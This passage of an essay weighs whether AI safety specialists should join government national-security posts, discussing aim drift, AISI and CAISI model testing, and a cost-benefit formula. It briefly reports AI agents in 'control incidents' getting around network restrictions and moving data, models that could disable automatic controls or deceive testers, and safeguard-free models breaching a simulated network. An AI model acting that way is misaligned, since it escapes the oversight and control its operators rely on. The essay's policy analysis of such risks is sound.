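Geoffrey Irving's time at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced models, gives some support to the view that recruits keep their aims inside government. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and he wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined because coordination on AI was important and had too few resources. After about two years in government, he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit to work on alignment. He wrote that his reasons for joining still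 held. He also thought that bureaucratic friction had eased over time, partly because the institute had gained more freedom by producing good results.

He did change his mind about where safety research should be done. When he left DeepMind, he thought most important safety research belonged inside AI companies, which had greater access to advanced models. He now thinks independent research matters much more, and he blames his earlier view partly on his "AI lab blinders" and on groupthink in the companies. If he is right, a specialist who stays at a company to protect her judgment may be absorbing its assumptions instead. A skeptic could answer that he learned at a government research institute to value the kind of work done there.

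Irving's experience at AISI may not carry over to a secret project. He held a senior post there and was surrounded by colleagues who took AI risks seriously. AISI publishes its research while also working with the security agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and its staff can sometimes criticize government publicly. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* quotes one of them, Wallich, as saying that the gap between what AI can do and how well governments oversee it was "still widening", though it presents this as a personal view. Irving also had reason to describe AISI warmly, because he was recruiting for it when he wrote his farewell and planned to stay on as an adviser.

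American accounts offer less evidence about whether recruits keep their aims. Dean Ball, a policy writer who led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan at the White House science office, left within months. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself* that he had no policy disagreement with the administration but missed writing for the public and the scrutiny that came with it. Ball isn't a safety specialist, though a specialist might miss the same scrutiny. Chris Fall became director of the civilian testing center, CAISI, in April 2026 and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CyberScoop reports that officials gave no details about why, so his departure isn't evidence that he was protesting or that his aims had changed.

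Specialists can also keep their judgment but have little influence. CAISI played only a minor part in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's models and to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT 5.6, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had far more influence.

Peurifoy is a better example of an insider who kept his aims and got results. But Sandia was supposed to make weapons safe, so he could argue that he was serving its mission. A specialist who thought an AGI project should stop would have to oppose the project's mission, which would make her aims much harder to keep.

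### Ways to guard against drift

None of these studies followed AI safety specialists or tested a way to prevent drift. A fellowship program could begin to fill the gap by recording applicants' views before placing them. It could then interview them again after two and five years, and compare those who took cleared posts with those who turned down offers. For now, specialists have to choose protections against drift on indirect evidence.

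A fixed term would limit how long the agency could influence a recruit and make it easier for her to leave. Some scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia found it harder to leave weapons work the longer they stayed. Some similar arrangements already exist, such as the guest research positions that CAISI has offered alongside federal jobs, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. But Cohn's perspective changed within weeks, and Jackson and colleagues found lasting differences after only nine months of service, so even a short term might not keep a recruit's aims from changing. It would also give her less time to earn the trust that makes an insider useful.

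Before joining, a specialist could write down what would make her resign, such as managers continuing a training run after a model had failed an agreed safety test. This might help her notice a gradual change in her aims. Cohn sometimes realized that an apparently new insight was something she had known before she entered the field, and a written record could have reminded her sooner. The specialist might later have good reason to revise her conditions, but she could require herself to explain, in a classified note if necessary, which new fact had changed her mind. If she couldn't name one, she should suspect that her aims had drifted.

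Specialists who entered in groups could consult one another, which Gusterson's interviews suggest might matter. Scientist after scientist told him that they thought about the ethics of their work but their colleagues didn't. They had no place at the laboratory to discuss it together, so they may have underestimated how many others shared their doubts. A few specialists with access to the same program could meet regularly and ask whether they still agreed with its direction. But the members of a group can also drift from their original aims together. Nearly everyone Cohn observed, hawk or dove, came to enjoy the strategists' language.

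An outside mentor would be less likely to drift with the group, and might notice that a specialist had stopped mentioning a risk that once worried her. But without access to the classified evidence, he might mistake reasonable learning for drift, or accept "you'd understand if you were cleared" too easily. A retired official who still held the right clearance could judge the evidence better, if the agency agreed that he needed to know it, though after years among the same kind of people he might share their blind spots.

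## What the posts are worth if no project comes

If the government never starts an AGI project, a specialist who entered early will have spent those years on an agency's ordinary work. Much of that work concerns risks that safety specialists already study. Horizon pointed out in June 2026 that some agencies with important duties under that month's presidential orders had only a handful of full-time AI staff, so one more expert could noticeably expand what an office did. Some of the jobs, including posts at the Energy Department, the civilian testing center and the Treasury, are unclassified, so a specialist can do useful work in them without the clearance a later project would require.

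### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Government testers assess whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. They often measure "uplift", which is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave its staff versions with weaker safeguards or none, so the testers could measure abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies took part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The center's agreements with developers also allowed tests in classified settings.

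Classified tests matter most for nuclear weapons. A company's staff can't judge whether a model has worked out a secret of warhead design if they aren't allowed to know the secret. Anthropic and the Energy Department ran the first test of an advanced model in a Top Secret setting in 2024. Horizon thinks the national laboratories could plausibly take on more of this work if the civilian center loses it. A specialist with a Q clearance could then test models there even if the laboratories never hosted an AGI project.

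Chemistry tests can be less secret. Scale AI and the center developed one together, and Scale AI ran it on about 30 models, using questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop reports that the models were generally right about half the time and the best about 67 percent of the time. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. But a high score on written questions doesn't establish that a model could help a novice make anything in a laboratory. The center has begun working on how to measure such help, and in November 2026 it asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An outside researcher can influence this guidance by commenting, but a staff member would help decide which comments to accept.

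Politics has limited what the testers can tell the public. In June, White House officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Earlier, while completing that month's executive order, they had told it to take down its May announcement of new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The center kept testing models internally and has since issued guidance, but the public can't learn from guidance how dangerous a particular model is. In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

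### What Britain's institute has done

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest example of safety specialists doing useful work for a government that isn't building AGI. Its staff worked with the security company SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. They gave each AI model a computer with network access but no login to the company's systems. Each model's only goal was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research section.

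Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI's testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. The network was small, lacked the cloud services most companies use, and had one important Windows protection turned off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. These flaws make the result less reliable for predicting attacks on real companies and, to a lesser degree, for comparing models.

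The findings quickly affected official advice. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, called the result a significant step up. He urged British organizations to revisit their risk assessments but warned them not to treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. A private testing group could have run a similar experiment, but it might have had more trouble getting models that had no safeguards or persuading officials to act on the results.

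AISI has succeeded partly because its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with attracting leading technical staff despite paying less than companies do. It also notes that AISI can't compel companies to share their models.

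That weakness became clear in September 2026, when news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AI minister announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. American testers depend less on another government's goodwill, but they can lose access too, as the NSA did with Mythos 5 in June.

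### Protecting models and responding to incidents

Government security specialists can help AI companies stop spies from stealing model weights. They can also help prevent distillation attacks, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. The company partnerships that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 serve this purpose. Agencies may use them to share threat intelligence and support security research that companies can't do alone. An alignment researcher could help design protections that still let safety teams experiment on the newest models.

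Preventing theft may delay attackers' access to similar cyber abilities by only months. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A few months could still give defenders time to repair software before attackers have equally good tools. Theft might matter more for other abilities, which this comparison didn't cover.

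Incident response is probably the ordinary government work closest to alignment. In October 2026 the NSA (2026), the civilian testing center and other agencies published ten practices for handling "control incidents" that occur while organizations train or test AI. In these incidents, an AI agent takes a significant real-world action that its user didn't intend, such as getting around network restrictions, moving sensitive data or breaking into another system. Specialists who study deceptive models could help responders decide which records to keep and when to shut an agent down.

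After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST, the center's parent body, planned to update its main guidance on computer incidents to cover AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also planned separate voluntary principles for highly capable agents that exceed their assigned tasks during training and testing. Participants warned that an agent's failures might unfold faster than people can respond. If so, responders would need automatic controls, and someone would have to test whether an agent could disable them.

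Civilian federal agencies must obey directives from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends their networks, while companies can ignore voluntary guidance. Horizon notes that after Trump's June executive order, CISA gave those agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous software flaws. A specialist at CISA might therefore have more power over the government's own systems than over the companies that build AI.

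### Military standards and treaty checks

Trump's June memorandum also gives alignment researchers a reason to work on military AI, because in it he told the security agencies to prioritize research on four properties of AI systems. The White House defines these properties in general terms. The questions below are invented examples of what a tester might ask.

| Property | Definition | Possible test question |
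|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Does it identify vehicles correctly in clear weather? |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Does it still identify them in fog, or after an enemy disguises them? |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives | Does it follow its orders when a forbidden shortcut would work better? |
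| Controllability | People can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary | Can an operator notice and stop an agent that exceeds its task? |

Steerability and controllability cover much of what alignment researchers study. But the agencies want these properties for their own missions, so they might fund work on a drone's navigation before work on a general-purpose model that deceives its testers. The research also depends on money from Congress. A specialist considering such a post should ask which systems she would study and whether the office already has a budget.

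Officials had until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks. A law firm predicts in a summary on Mondaq that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements. If the firm is right, a specialist who improved a required test could affect every company that sells AI to the security agencies. Trump also asked for plans for a test range. He ordered the Pentagon to revise its main directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, so an expert who lost an argument about it one year could try again the next.

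EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service". The memorandum's main purpose is to get the newest models into use quickly, and a tester who recommended delay would work against that. If her managers ignored her findings but advertised that she had tested the system, her work could do more harm than good.

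Intelligence analysts could do useful work for a future AI treaty. The memorandum makes foreign AI, including chips, models and government policies, a priority for intelligence collection. Analysts who learned to estimate what a foreign developer had trained, and on how many chips, could later help check whether its government was obeying a limit. They would need ways to inspect sensitive systems without exposing secrets. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the civilian testing center began working in March with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential, which may be a small start. Without a treaty, the same skills would still help officials avoid exaggerating China's progress.

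### What a specialist gives up

The largest loss from moving a safety expert into a national security post may be the research she would otherwise have done. A good alignment method could make every developer's models safer, including those of a later government project. But the size of the loss depends on who would replace her. A company with hundreds of safety researchers might hire someone nearly as good, while a small nonprofit could lose the only person able to lead a research project.

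Pay is easier to measure. At 2025 rates, an engineer who moved from the median salary at an AI company to the top of the ordinary federal scale would give up more than $300,000 a year. If she would have donated part of it to safety research, the lost donations count too. A researcher at a university or nonprofit would probably lose much less.

Joining a civilian office may not protect an expert's freedom to publish. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, yet its staff had to stop releasing their assessments. An academic who took a testing post to produce public evidence about dangerous models could lose her main reason for being there, though one who mainly wanted to warn officials might mind much less.

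Her technical knowledge could also go out of date. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, so an official who had last worked closely with the older model might badly underestimate its successor. Someone who regularly tested unreleased models would keep up better than someone who spent two years writing purchasing rules.

The federal cuts of 2025 also showed how insecure government jobs can be. Horizon reported in June 2026 that CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director. The remaining staff had taken on new AI duties, so a recruit there might be badly needed but have little support.

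Senior posts can be even less secure. In April 2026 CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job only days when the White House asked him to resign. Hindustan Times reports that some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. If they were right, a specialist could lose a government job because of her former employer, however well she did the work. Before leaving a company, she could ask for a written promise that she may return, but the value of the company's shares or the job market might have changed a lot by then.

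### How timelines affect the choice

Recruiters have urged specialists to enter public service quickly. In June 2026, Horizon recommended trying it during the next six months, which end in December. It also said existing clearances were unusually valuable for anyone who wanted to start immediately. Horizon had a reason to stress urgency because it was recruiting for its own fellowship, but the staff shortage it described was real.

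Its other advice makes long-range planning look harder. Agencies' roles could change again within six months, and the next important risks might come from a different field. Most official attention in 2026 went to cyberattacks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, expects AI to have a similar impact on biology soon, while skeptics reply that biological work takes time in a laboratory. If Ball is right, offices that deal with disease and biological weapons might suddenly need AI testers.

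A specialist who expects AGI within two or three years should probably favor an unclassified post she can start now. If her agency would sponsor her, she could apply for a clearance while doing useful work. A post that required full intelligence vetting might take a year to begin, and much of that time before AGI would have passed. But short timelines also make her remaining years of research more valuable, so they aren't automatically a reason to join the government.

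An AI safety expert who expects AGI to take ten years or more has less reason to hurry. She could build technical skills first, or try a short government term and return to research. If she took a post requiring a security clearance now, mainly to prepare for a distant project, she would have to keep a suitable job through several elections and might leave before the project began.

### A comparison with waiting outside

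A simple formula can bring these considerations together:

D = p(r·a1 − a0)d + v − w − h

D is the advantage of entering early over waiting outside, so early entry is better if D is positive. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a government AGI project | 0.2 |
| a1 | Chance of holding a relevant post at launch after entering early | 0.3 |
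| a0 | The same chance after waiting outside | 0.1 |
| r | Share of her original aims that an early entrant keeps | 1 |
| d | Value of holding the post at launch | 10 |
| v | Value of ordinary work inside government | 1 |
| w | Value of ordinary work outside | 1.2 |
| h | Harm from hastening a project | 0.1 |

Entering early raises the specialist's chance of holding a relevant post from 0.1 to 0.3. Multiplying that increase of 0.2 by the 0.2 chance of a project and the post's value of 10 gives 0.4. Her ordinary work inside is worth 0.2 less than her work outside, and hastening subtracts another 0.1. D is therefore 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1, or +0.1, so she should enter early, but only by a small margin.

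Small changes can reverse the answer. Each row below changes one value and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | D |
|---|---|
| None | +0.10 |
| She keeps 80 percent of her aims (r = 0.8) | −0.02 |
| A project is less likely (p = 0.15) | 0 |
| Waiting gives her a better chance of a post (a0 = 0.2) | −0.10 |
| Her outside work is worth more (w = 1.4) | −0.10 |
| Her inside work is worth more (v = 1.3) | +0.40 |

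If she keeps all her aims (r = 1), the break-even chance of a project is 0.15. If p stays at 0.2, she must keep about 83 percent of them for early entry to be worthwhile. If she would keep less than a third, entering early would reduce her expected benefit to a project, because r·a1 would fall below a0.

Whether she should enter often depends on how v compares with w, because she will do ordinary work whether or not a project comes. In the example, she has only a 4 percent chance of getting a project post that she would have missed by waiting, so a post worth 10 adds just 0.4 to the case for entering. Raising w from 1.2 to 1.3, an increase of less than 10 percent, would cancel the whole advantage. If v were greater than w and h combined, she should join the government even if she were certain that no project would come.

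Ordinary work matters more the longer the wait for a project. Suppose the invented values of v and w cover two years of work. Over six years at the same yearly rates, they would be 3 and 3.6, and D would fall to −0.3. If the government job were more valuable, a longer wait would instead strengthen the case for entering. A launch within a few months could also make early entry pointless, because a specialist still waiting for her clearance would have gained little over someone outside government.

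Someone who thinks a project could decide humanity's future may want to set d far above 10, but raising d alone would exaggerate the case for entering early. With d at 1,000, the project term would be worth 40 and the original values of v and w would hardly matter. Those values should probably rise too, because if a project's mistakes could cause a catastrophe, so could a private company's, and tests or alignment research might help prevent either. The harm from hastening a dangerous project would also be greater.

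The formula assumes that a specialist who waits keeps all her aims, although companies can change people's aims too. An early entrant whose aims changed enough might do harm, and r should then be negative. The formula also gives both people the same value once they have a project post, but one might have better technical skills and the other more trust from her colleagues.

Two specialists who agree about the chance of a project could still reasonably choose differently. One might lead an alignment team that would struggle to replace her, and be offered a job as a general policy analyst at an agency. The other might be one of hundreds of researchers at a large company, and be offered a job testing unreleased models in an office with three AI experts. For the first, w is probably much higher than v, and for the second it may well be lower.
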